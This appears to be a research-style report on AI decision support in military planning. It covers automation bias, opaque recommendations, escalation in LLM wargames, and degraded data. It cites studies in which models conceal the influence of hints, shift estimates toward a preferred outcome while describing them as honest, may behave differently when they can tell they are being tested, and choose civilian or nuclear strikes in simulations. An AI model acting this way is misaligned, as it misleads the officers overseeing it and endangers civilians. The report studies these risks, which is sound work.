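*U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (The Yeshiva World, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven. The system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. Staff also draw on more public information and follow stricter rules for refreshing a target before a strike. Maven still cannot correct an old entry in the military's main intelligence databases.

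These changes address the failure at Minab directly, but they also give reviewers the absence of an alert to rely on. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 targets have outdated records and that reviewers working alone find half of them, missing ten. A new alert flags 80 per cent, or 16, and reviewers act on every alert. If they go on checking the other targets as before, they find two of the remaining four. If they stop checking targets without an alert, they miss all four, which is still fewer than the ten they missed when working alone.

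The result is worse if the alert finds only 40 per cent of the outdated records. The other twelve then have no alert, and if reviewers have stopped looking, all twelve get through, two more than before the upgrade. An alert helps reviewers who keep checking, but it helps those who stop only if it finds more errors than they used to find themselves. Central Command has not published a detection rate for the new alerts.

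### Training people to disagree

Training is the most commonly proposed remedy for automation bias. The West Point results are encouraging, but they don't show which part of the cadets' education helped, if any did. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a little knowledge could make people trust AI more, so a one-hour introduction to AI might be worse than none. But their survey compared different people at one time and did not follow anyone through a course.

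In the CSET study, Kahn and colleagues recommend qualification standards that make sure users understand a system's limits. These standards would have to be updated as the software changes. For example, when Tesla recalled two million cars in 2023, it sent drivers a software update that added alerts, but it provided no training. American regulators opened a new investigation into the update within months. Maven's users likewise need to learn what its new alerts can miss as well as what they can find.

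Designers can also build in limits. Airbus uses hard limits, which pilots cannot exceed, while Boeing generally uses soft limits, which warn pilots but allow an override. Kahn and colleagues conclude that either approach can work if the manufacturer applies it consistently and explains it to users. In a targeting program, a hard limit might block a strike order if the newest image of the building were more than 30 days old. A soft limit would only display a warning, which a hurried officer could dismiss. A hard limit would be safer for a fixed building but could stop a crew from defending itself against a mobile launcher.

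### Answering before seeing the advice

A headquarters could require officers to write down their own answer before they see the software's advice. Every participant in the aircraft experiments answered first, and the cadets still went along with wrong advice about 8 per cent of the time. Because nobody saw the advice first, the experiments do not show how much answering first helps. An officer whose software opens with ten finished plans sees the advice first and may do worse.

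Having the officer write a full plan before seeing the AI's recommendation would remove most of the time saving. It would be quicker to have the officer first answer one narrow question, such as what the building is used for now and what evidence supports that. At Minab, an honest answer would have included the age of the evidence.

### Planting errors and slowing down

Supervisors can also mix known bad plans in with the real ones to measure what share of them reviewers catch, a figure that has not been published for the Air Force sprints. Airport security services similarly project images of weapons onto X-ray scans of luggage. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted plans, the estimated catch rate is 60 per cent, with a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Planted plans may also keep reviewers alert, because reviewers no longer see hundreds of good plans in a row.

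Errors planted to test reviewers must resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to spot the fakes. The software must also withdraw a planted plan as soon as someone approves it, because a fake order that reached an aircrew could kill people. Starting these tests in exercises is safer, although reviewers may be more careful there than they would be weeks into a war.

The remaining option is to spend more time on the cases where an error would do the most harm. Suppose a quick check catches 20 per cent of bad plans and a slow check catches 60 per cent, but staff have time to check only 100 of 1,000 plans slowly. If 30 of the 1,000 plans are bad, 24 get through with quick checks alone. Slow checks on 100 plans chosen at random reduce that only to about 23. If staff choose the 100 using a rule that picks out half of the bad plans, 18 get through.

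The benefit therefore depends on the rule for choosing which recommendations go to reviewers. A rule that selects those in which the software has least confidence could miss a fixed building that had been on a military target list for years, because it might look like one of the safest entries. A better rule for such targets would consider the age of the newest image, the number of people who might be nearby, and whether anyone had looked for a school.

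## Opaque recommendations and what explanations add

A recommendation is opaque when its user cannot inspect the data, assumptions or reasoning behind it well enough to check it. For example, a reviewer can take the age of an image into account only if the software shows it. The usual proposal is to have the software explain its recommendations, but this helps with only some of the causes of opacity.

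### Four sources of opacity

Suppose software handles the three-aircraft diversion described earlier and recommends sending aircraft C to field S. An officer asks why it did not recommend A, which is closer.

When a language model chooses a plan, it does so through billions of multiplications that nobody can read as reasons. Asking again is a poor check because the same question can produce a different answer and explanation, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, Johansson and Riihonen (2025) repeated a conversation with Microsoft Copilot on another day and got new suggestions for no apparent reason. The remedy is to test the model on many cases, or to give the choice to a solver whose rules officers can read.

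A solver does not help if the officer cannot trace its data. The officer may see that S is closed until minute 30, but not who reported it or when. Recording the source and time of each report solves this problem, and the same record prevents double counting in data fusion.

Chaining tools from different suppliers can also make an error hard to trace. Colonel Zall told DefenseScoop that the Air Force's separate programs for each battle-management decision would work "behind the glass, mostly transparent to them", meaning that battle managers would hardly notice them. One company's program might turn the jamming schedule into an opening time, while another's builds the plan. If the opening time were wrong, each supplier could explain its own step and still not know where the error arose. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025)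 calls for transparency in each layer of such a system and in the combination, which it describes as very hard to achieve. A buyer could at least require every supplier to write to one shared log, so that an investigator can follow a figure from the original message to the plan.

Some recommendations are opaque because the people who know the reasons may not share them. If the jamming schedule is too highly classified for the air planners, the electronic-warfare cell could tell them that S is unusable until 0300 without saying why. AI companies also withhold information. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, note that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what seems to be a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the original text. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*,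 accept that developers have legitimate reasons for this, since rivals could train their own models on the raw text. They recommend giving vetted outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers, access to it. That would help a defence ministry's testers, but the officer on shift would still have only the summary.

### What an explanation has to do

Explanations are meant to help a commander see why the software recommends a plan, spot a bad reason and reject the plan. This works only if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it describes what actually produced the recommendation, if the commander can understand it before the decision is due, and if it reveals the error. If any of these conditions isn't met, the commander may become more confident without being better informed.

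### Is the stated reasoning faithful?

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Researchers often test whether this reasoning is faithful by asking a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a note that a professor favours answer C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

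Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, cites a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Young then tested twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download, on 498 questions. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, so the results depend partly on the classification method.

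Users often see only a model's final answer, which reveals less than its reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched for hint-related words in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. The words appeared in the reasoning but not the answer in 55.4 per cent of cases, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence about two-thirds of the time. A keyword search is crude, but it seems unlikely to account for a gap that large.

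A planning system would pick up most hints about people's preferences from the messages and documents it reads. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) planted signs of a person's preferences, such as political views, either in the user's message or in material returned by a software tool. All 15 open-weight models tested were less likely to disclose a decision to tailor the answer when the preference came through a tool. They were also less likely to disclose it when they had to infer the preference from raw emails or notes than when they read a summary. In a headquarters, a model might find in the chat logs that the general dislikes field N, rank the plans accordingly, and give other reasons for the ranking. An instruction to attribute all information to its source narrowed the disclosure gap between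 tools and messages in seven models but widened it in four.

Hint tests are less informative for the newest models, which often ignore the hints. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested instead whether a model's own values influenced its answers. Models were asked for estimates, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. Without bias, estimates would fall on the good side half the time. Those from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90 per cent of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 about 58 per cent. Gemini's reasoning often stated the aim of reaching the good side, whereas Claude's often described the estimate as honest while moving it step by step across the threshold.

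Betley and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results, because they developed most of their tests on Claude. Questions about giraffe spots are also very different from military estimates. But planners use thresholds too. For example, a commander may need permission if expected losses exceed a certain level, and it would be hard to notice an estimate drifting to the convenient side of that threshold.

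In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that a model's explanations do help others predict what it will do in similar cases. Across 18 models, explanations removed 11 to 37 per cent of the predictors' errors. However, some explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. This happened with 6.4 per cent of explanations from Claude Opus 4.5 and 7.7 per cent from GPT-5.2. An officer can learn something from such explanations about how a model tends to decide, but they are not a reliable record of any one decision.

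Newer models may be harder to check. Davies and Bearman report OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is substantially harder to monitor through its chain of thought than earlier models. But Anthropic's internal scores for unfaithful reasoning have improved in its more powerful models. No leading developer publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, so a military buyer cannot look up the rate of unfaithful reasoning for the model in its planning tool.

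### Reading it in time

Raw reasoning is long. If the text behind one plan runs to 3,000 words, an officer who reads 250 words a minute needs 12 minutes to read it, and two hours to read the text behind ten plans. Crews in the second Air Force sprint wrote three plans by hand in far less than two hours.

A summary of a model's reasoning is faster to read than the original but may give a different account. Betley and colleagues found that summaries of Claude's reasoning looked more candid than the original, probably partly because some summaries omitted Claude's claims to be honest. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) argues that models designed to be explainable can be just as opaque in practice as models that offer no explanation.

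### Good explanations of wrong answers

The explanation "C goes to S because S reopens before C arrives" may be faithful to the system's reasoning and easy to understand. But if the electronic-warfare cell extended the jamming at midnight, the plan still fails, and the officer couldn't tell that from the explanation.

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) reports an early large test of whether explanations help people catch an AI's errors. About 100 people per group used an AI's advice to judge whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or to answer logic questions from the American law-school entrance test. People who saw explanations were not significantly more accurate than those who saw only the AI's confidence. When the AI was wrong, explanations made people less accurate on the beer reviews and logic questions but more accurate on the book reviews, where most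 people could see the AI's mistakes themselves.

The problem has persisted with language models, which write more fluent explanations. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions along with answers from a fictional chatbot.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted a right answer | Accepted a wrong answer |
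|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People often accepted the wrong answers because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Links alone cut acceptance of wrong answers by ten percentage points, but adding an explanation reversed most of that reduction. The links helped even though 189 of the 308 people never opened one. People accepted 69.7 per cent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 per cent when it was consistent, so a supplier who polishes the explanations may remove a useful warning.

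Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, found that explanations clearly helped people answer logic questions. People who saw a language model's explanations corrected 47.5 per cent of its wrong answers, compared with 27.5 per cent for people who saw only its answers. With explanations, people were 72.5 per cent accurate overall, while the AI alone was 60 per cent accurate. On visual puzzles, explanations added nothing to the answer alone. Each group had only 20 people, but the contrast fits the theory in Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation is useful only as far as it lets a person verify the answer. A reader can test each step of a logic question because all the facts are on the page, whereas the decisive fact in the diversion problem is in another cell's files.

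Software could also present arguments against its own plan. Palod and colleagues asked people to judge answers, half of them wrong, to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of the participants to solve. People accepted about 58 per cent of the wrong answers after reading an argument in favour, 53 per cent with no argument, and 47 per cent after reading arguments on both sides. The result is promising but unsettled, because each group had 25 people judging four wrong answers each, which gives every figure a standard error of about five points.

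### Two versions of one recommendation

An explanation gives reasons for a choice, but a recommendation is checkable only if it gives statements that someone can confirm without trusting the software that made the choice. The table compares a bare ranking with a checkable recommendation for the same diversion, ordered at 0230. The fuel figures and message times are invented.

| | Bare ranking | Checkable recommendation |
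|---|---|---|
| Choice | 1. A and B to N, C to S | A and B to N, C to S; 90 minutes of flying in total |
| Alternatives | 2. A and C to N, B to S | Rejected: A to S (80 minutes), because A would arrive before S reopens. Rejected: B to S (105 minutes), because it takes longer |
| Data and dates | | Positions and fuel: aircraft data link, 0228. Free places: airfield messages, 0150. Jamming schedule: electronic-warfare cell, 2140 |
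| Binding constraints | | N has two places and S has one. S has no landing aids until 0300 |
| Safety margins | | C reaches S at 0310, ten minutes after it reopens, with fuel for 15 more minutes |
| What would reverse the choice | | If S reopens by 0255, send A there. If it reopens between 0311 and 0330, send B, fuel permitting |

The officer can see that the choice depends on the oldest entry, a jamming schedule issued nearly five hours earlier. She can check it with one call to the electronic-warfare cell. If S will reopen after 0255 and no later than 0310, she keeps the plan. If the cell now expects S to reopen at 0320, she sends B to S and C to N before either has wasted fuel.

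None of this requires a faithful account of the model's reasoning. Even if the model preferred the plan for a bad reason, the fuel and the opening time can still be checked. A separate program should calculate the margins from the original records, because margins written by the language model are no more reliable than its explanation.

The format has limits. If the software never received the jamming schedule, it would recommend the 80-minute plan and list two sources instead of three. A fixed line reading "jamming schedule: none received" would make the gap visible. Some participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues wrote that links made an answer more credible just by being there, so a neat list of sources may reassure people who never check it. Fok and Weld think most tasks do not allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. Nobody can look up how an enemy commander will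 react, for example, so for those parts of a plan the commander using the tool has to rely on judgement and on the tool's record.

### When the opaque tool is safer

A tool's record can matter more than its explanations. The program in the section on automation bias was right 97 per cent of the time, and its relaxed reviewers approved 24 bad plans in every 1,000. Suppose that program were opaque, and a rival explained itself but was right only 90 per cent of the time. The rival's reviewers would have to catch 76 per cent of its errors to let through as few bad plans. In the logic test by Cohen and colleagues, even the most successful group corrected fewer than half of the errors.

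The same researchers also calculated how a simple rule would have performed on the visual puzzles. The rule accepts the AI's answer when the AI rates it far above the runner-up, and otherwise keeps the person's answer. It would have been right 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for the people who saw the AI's probabilities and decided for themselves. The researchers did this calculation afterwards, using those same people's answers, so the rule still needs to be tested in its own trial.

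The case for the opaque tool holds if it was tested on problems like those it will face, its errors do no more harm than the other tool's, and someone would notice if its accuracy fell. Assigning aircraft to airfields in peacetime comes fairly close to meeting these conditions, but fighting an opponent who changes tactics and feeds false data to the sensors does not. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* argues that nobody can be fully confident how an opaque system will behave in a particular deployment.

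Even the planner that is 97 per cent accurate will send an aircraft to a closed field if its jamming schedule is out of date. A buyer who prefers it for its accuracy can still require the source and date of every input, and can have a separate program calculate the margins and identify the facts that would reverse the choice.

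## Escalation and legal risk in language models' recommendations

A recommendation can list its sources, dates and safety margins and still reflect a preference that nobody in the headquarters chose. Suppose the transmitter beside the helicopters' route really is a jammer. A fighter could get the helicopters through by jamming it for eight minutes or by bombing it. Bombing is more certain to work, but it may kill people who live nearby, and the enemy may retaliate. Ranking bombing first implies a judgment about how much those risks matter. An officer who accepts the top option adopts that judgment, perhaps without noticing.

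An officer can read the weights that someone gave to each goal in a solver, but a language model has no such list. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) suggest, without testing the idea, that some of a model's preferences come from its training text, because scholars of international relations write more about how nations escalate than about how they calm a crisis. Preferences can also come from the wording of the prompt, the options on offer, and later training in which developers reward the answers people like.

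### Two experiments from 2024

In each simulation, Rivera and colleagues had one language model control eight invented nations for 14 days. Each day, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use, and ran ten simulations for each combination of five models and three opening situations.

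All five models escalated at first, even when the game began without a conflict, and none had de-escalated significantly by the end. In that scenario, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from 10 to 26, and 0.2 per cent of its actions were nuclear strikes. GPT-4 never used nuclear weapons, but a version without the later training used them in about 7 per cent of its actions, so that training probably made a large difference.

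Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) added a human comparison in *Human vs. Machine*. They had 48 teams, made up of 214 national security experts, play through a crisis between the United States and China near the Taiwan Strait. The teams first recommended rules of engagement, the orders that state when forces may fire, for a new AI-enabled weapon. They then planned a response after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Three OpenAI models simulated similar teams.

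GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. GPT-4 matched the experts on ten actions and GPT-4o on nine, so the more capable models were less like the experts. GPT-4 and GPT-4o let the AI weapon select targets more often, but all three models also chose "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the experts did, so the more capable models were not simply more aggressive.

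The models also responded oddly to instructions. Describing the simulated players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. Adding the president's priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 fire at Chinese vessels more often, although one priority was to avoid escalation. The other two, protecting American lives and protecting the carrier group, ranked higher, which may explain the result.

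### Nuclear crises in 2026

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other and against copies of themselves in 21 games between two nuclear-armed states. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action without seeing the other's choice.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Models' moves reached all-out nuclear war, the top of the scale, three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two times a rule that simulated accidents raised an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to that level. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing.

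GPT-5.2 played very differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost all four of its matches against other models. With one, it used them in every game and won six of eight matches. Payne notes that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change. Even so, a buyer who tested the model only without deadlines would have misjudged it.

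The game also rewarded escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. The 95 per cent figure therefore measures play under those rules and does not predict what a model would advise in a real crisis.

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to choose a course of action in 151 expert-written scenarios, 76 of which concerned escalation, and used no such scoring. They changed the country and added sentences to make 9,514 prompts, and gave each one to every model five times.

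In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats, and nuclear use made up no more than 2 per cent of any model's answers. Two added sentences, one describing a threat to the state's survival and the other raising the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, increased the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 for both GPT-5.2 and GLM. They had no significant effect on the other five models.

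The language a model reasons in can affect its recommendations more than sentences added to the prompt. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) had models advise a nuclear-armed nation in a board game against an opponent that could not retaliate. When the nation was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 per cent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. With an English prompt, it recommended a launch in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. Five of the nine models recommended a launch in most runs whatever the language. The rates are artificial because launching always guaranteed victory and the prompt deliberately left out civilians and ethics. But the results suggest that American and Japanese officers in one headquarters could get different advice from the same model.

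### Which country, which side

In the benchmark by Jensen and colleagues, changing the country a model advised affected its answers more than the added sentences did. On average, models chose a nuclear option in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and in 10 per cent when they advised the United States. The researchers do not call this difference bias, because some states threaten early nuclear use and others rule it out. In a smaller follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China cited its policy of never using nuclear weapons first.

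The pattern also depends on the question. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes an earlier study by Jensen's group in which models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. Jensen and colleagues also cite a test based on United Nations Security Council records, in which models generally favoured Western nations and disfavoured Russia. A similar bias could affect a model's answer when a battle manager asks whether an unidentified aircraft is hostile, but neither study tested this.

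### Red lines and grey zones

The law of war requires forces to distinguish military targets from civilians and civilian objects. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested whether models follow this rule, using a modified version of Rivera and colleagues' game. In each simulation, one model ran six nations through 14 turns of an air conflict set in Eastern Europe, the Middle East or the South China Sea. Each nation could take three actions a turn from a menu of 30.

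Fifteen of the 30 actions were strikes. Five had military targets, and five had civilian ones, such as a hospital or a refugee camp. The other five had targets with both military and civilian uses, such as a railway station or power plant. Attacking these may be lawful, depending partly on whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military gain. Each model played 30 simulations.

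| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 | 67% | 3.5 | 17.4 |
| GPT-4o | About 33% | 1.5 | 16.8 |
| Gemini-2.5 | 17% | 0.9 | 14.8 |

The models differed much more in how often they broke a clear legal rule than in how often they hit dual-use targets, where the differences could be due to chance. Strikes also became more harmful as the games went on. Drinkall gave each civilian and dual-use target a casualty score based on three past strikes of the same kind, and the average score per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

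The region did not significantly affect the number of civilian strikes, but it did affect the number of dual-use strikes for two models. For example, Gemini-2.5 chose 82 per cent more dual-use strikes in the Middle East than in the South China Sea.

With six nations taking three actions a turn, a simulation allowed up to 252 actions, so even LLaMA's civilian strikes made up only about 1.4 per cent of that maximum. A low rate per decision can still produce a violation in most campaigns. If one plan in 100 contained an unlawful strike, a headquarters that generated 200 independent plans would have an 87 per cent chance of getting at least one such plan.

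### From head of state to battle manager

Most of these experiments put a model in charge of a country. A battle-management tool supports an officer who already has a mission, limited forces and rules of engagement, and nuclear weapons are not among the options. The experiments' rates of nuclear use therefore do not apply to such tools. The closest match to battle management is the first decision in the game by Lamparth and colleagues, which concerns rules of engagement for a single weapon.

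Some of the conditions that changed the models' choices also exist in a headquarters. Battle managers work to deadlines, the software may score plans by targets destroyed, and someone decides which options the model can choose from. Drinkall accepts that offering so many strike options may have encouraged aggression. A planning tool whose database lists forty weapons and no way to contact the other side would have the same flaw.

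The civilian strikes are harder to interpret. The models chose targets plainly labelled in the menu as a hospital or a refugee camp, and a human reviewer would probably notice such a choice. At Minab, a school was listed in the database as a military facility, so a model that never picks a target labelled "school" would not have prevented that strike.

Payne responds to the criticism that the Cold War details in his scenarios led the models to act out the Cold War. Each model played both sides and kept its own style on both, and the three models behaved very differently when given identical descriptions. This is good evidence that the descriptions did not cause the differences between models, but the descriptions or the territory rule could still have made all three more aggressive.

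Elbaum and Panter object that researchers blamed the models for the effects of careless prompting. They repeated part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. An instruction of fewer than 50 words to think about de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57 per cent and eliminated nuclear strikes. Removing almost all randomness from the model's answers cut the score by 48 per cent. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

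The remedy is easy to apply and worth using, but it was tested on only one model. If 50 words can halve escalation, other wording could presumably raise it, as GPT-3.5's response to the president's priorities suggests. The game also did not measure whether the nations achieved their goals. A prompt that makes a planner more cautious might also make it give up on the goal, for example by recommending that the pilot be left behind.

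Models may also behave differently if they can tell they are being tested. Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real consequences and did not mention the simulation. Touchent told the models that the task was an academic game, because several had refused to answer a direct question about nuclear use. Neither approach shows how the same model would behave with messages from a real headquarters, where it might be more careful or refuse to help.

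The newest models in these studies include GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the results do not cover the models released in late 2026. Jensen and colleagues limit their findings to the versions they tested. Newer models could be more or less restrained, and a buyer would have to rerun the tests to find out.

### Different answers to the same question

Jensen and colleagues ran each prompt in their escalation scenarios five times, and all five answers matched in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent of cases, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers shuffled the order of the options each time, which may account for a little of the variation.

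Models may answer narrower questions more consistently. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found that five models gave inconsistent written advice, but were less inconsistent when they had to respond to a specific incident. The researchers suggest this was because fewer responses were reasonable. That would favour battle management, although models in the nuclear benchmark were inconsistent even with only five options.

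Suppose a model recommends jamming the transmitter in 80 per cent of runs and bombing it in the rest. Two officers who ask separately will get different answers in

2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

or 32 per cent of cases. Each sees one confident recommendation. If the software ran the question ten times and displayed "jam 8, bomb 2", both officers would know that the choice was close.

A model can be consistent and still be unsafe. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model, giving the same answer in all five runs for 72 per cent of the escalation prompts, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

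### One model in every headquarters

Headquarters that share a model may also share its mistakes. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call this "algorithmic monoculture". They argue, without measuring the effect, that shared AI systems reduce the variety of thinking that helps commanders recognise deception and surprise. Simple arithmetic supports part of their argument.

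Headquarters that use the same model are more likely to all be wrong at once, as are ten options on one menu, because their errors can share a cause. If each of five headquarters has a 10 per cent chance of misjudging a situation, all five will be wrong in one case in 100,000 when their errors are independent, but in one case in ten when a shared model makes the same error everywhere. No neighbouring headquarters would then be able to question the mistake.

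A model that gives inconsistent recommendations can still bias many headquarters in the same direction. If it recommends bombing in 20 per cent of runs of a scenario in which most commanders would never bomb, the headquarters using it will get different answers, but together they will bomb too often.

### Constraints, lawyers and second models

Hard constraints, enforced by a separate program, work well for clear legal limits. Deleting the five civilian targets from Drinkall's menu would have made those strikes impossible. The models could still have chosen dual-use strikes, which numbered about 15 to 17 per simulation, and might have chosen more of them instead. There is no simple rule for deciding whether the expected harm from bombing a railway station is excessive, and any rule depends on the database's labels being correct.

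Lawyers can judge the dual-use cases if they have time, but one lawyer would need almost three hours to review 17 strikes at ten minutes each. Legal review also covers only whether a plan is lawful, not whether it is the best one. Jamming and bombing the transmitter may both be lawful, so a lawyer could approve either without correcting a ranking that puts bombing above jamming.

A headquarters could also put the same question to a second model. Jensen and colleagues found significant differences in escalation between 27 of 28 pairs of models, so a second answer would often show that the first reflected that model's preference. No pair differed significantly on whether states should acquire nuclear weapons, so a second model would add little on that question.

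When models disagree, it is more useful for an officer to look closer than to follow the majority. In Touchent's English scenario where the nation was already winning, four of the nine models launched an unnecessary nuclear strike in every run, and four others did so in some runs. At those rates, if each model had cast one vote, a majority would have chosen to launch about 94 per cent of the time.

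None of these experiments tested hard constraints or legal review in a working headquarters. For the choice between jamming and bombing, the most direct remedy is for the commander to state a preference in advance, for example by ordering the staff to jam unless that would endanger the helicopters. A separate program can then rank the plans by that rule, which officers can read and challenge.

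## Lost links, deception and false data

A ranking rule that officers can read, such as "jam unless that would endanger the helicopters", still depends on the software's data about the jammer and the helicopters. In a contested environment, where an opponent jams, deceives, hacks or attacks the systems in use, a planning tool may have missing, late or misleading data, or its software may be compromised.

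Data is missing when a report never arrives. If the drone watching the ridge loses its radio link at 0230, the tool receives no sighting of a missile launcher there. It will then route the helicopters over the ridge, unless its designers have built it to distinguish an area seen to be empty from one that nobody is watching. Late data was correct when reported but may be out of date when it arrives. If a 0230 report of a launcher at the bridge reaches the tool at 0250, the launcher may have driven off, and a route planned to avoid the bridge may cross its new position.

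Misleading data can arrive promptly and in order. If the opponent sets up a decoy transmitter, for example, the tool may assign a fighter to jam it even though it threatens nobody. In compromised software, someone has tampered with the program or its stored records so that it drops a constraint or reorders the proposed courses of action, even though every incoming report may be correct.

These conditions need different remedies. The National Academies' *Advanced Battle Management System* (2022), a study of the Air Force's contribution to CJADC2, called for availability, meaning that data and computing are there when needed, and integrity, meaning that nobody has altered them. A second satellite link improves availability, so it helps with missing and late reports, but it also delivers false reports just as quickly.

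### How confidence survives bad input

Take a classifier that knows three kinds of transmitter: jammers, radars and telephone masts. Many classifiers give each category a score and convert the scores into percentages that add up to 100. If a signal scores 5 as a jammer, 1 as a radar and 0 as a mast, the standard formula gives the jammer

e⁵ ÷ (e⁵ + e¹ + e⁰) = 0.98

Now the opponent switches on a device unlike anything in the classifier's training data, so all the scores are four points lower: 1, −3 and −4.

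e¹ ÷ (e¹ + e⁻³ + e⁻⁴) = 0.98

The percentage is the same because it depends only on the gaps between the scores. The classifier cannot output "none of these" unless its designer adds that option. The planning tool then receives the label "jammer, 98 per cent" and calculates a jamming schedule to the minute. Its arithmetic is correct, but the schedule's precision makes the label look better supported than it is.

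### Sixty seconds without an update

The harm from late data depends on what the data describes. After 60 seconds without an update, an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second may be 15 kilometres from its last reported position, while a ship moving at 10 metres per second will be at most 600 metres away.

| Object | Speed | Distance in 60 seconds | Area to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 250 m/s | 15 km | About 707 km² |
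| Ship | 10 m/s | 600 m | About 1.1 km² |
| Satellite in low orbit | About 7,500 m/s | About 450 km | Very small, because the orbit is predictable |

The satellite travels thirty times as far as the aircraft in the same time, but planners can predict its position from its orbit unless its operators fire its engines. An hour-old satellite track may therefore be more useful than a minute-old aircraft track.

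Designers can set a time limit on position data by dividing the error a plan can tolerate by the object's speed. If the plan still works when a position is wrong by 3 kilometres, an aircraft report expires after 12 seconds and a ship report after five minutes. A single limit for every symbol on the map would either discard ship reports that are still usable or keep aircraft reports that are out of date.

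That sum doesn't work for radio conditions and cyber access, which can change without anything moving. An opponent can turn on a jammer in a lorry that has been parked for a week, and a network administrator can unknowingly close off access with a routine update. The age of the last check still matters, because the chance that the information is still correct falls with time. If defenders close one in ten such accesses each week, the chance that one still works after four weeks is 0.9⁴, or 66 per cent. A planning tool that lists the cyber option as "available" should show when somebody last confirmed it.

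### Robustness and graceful degradation

A system is robust if it performs acceptably under the bad conditions it is likely to meet. It degrades gracefully if it loses functions a few at a time as conditions get even worse, and users can see which ones it has lost. For example, a tool that loses some of its sources degrades gracefully if it drops from ten options to two and lists the missing sources, but not if it keeps offering ten options based on a map that has stopped updating.

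Plans can be robust too. Imagine that plan A needs constant contact with headquarters and plan B does not. A has a 95 per cent chance of success if the links hold and 40 per cent if they fail. B has 85 and 80 per cent. If *q* is the chance that the links fail, A is better only when

0.95(1 − q) + 0.40q > 0.85(1 − q) + 0.80q, or q < 0.2

Software that assumes working links will always put A first. A commander who expects a one-in-three chance of losing them should choose B.

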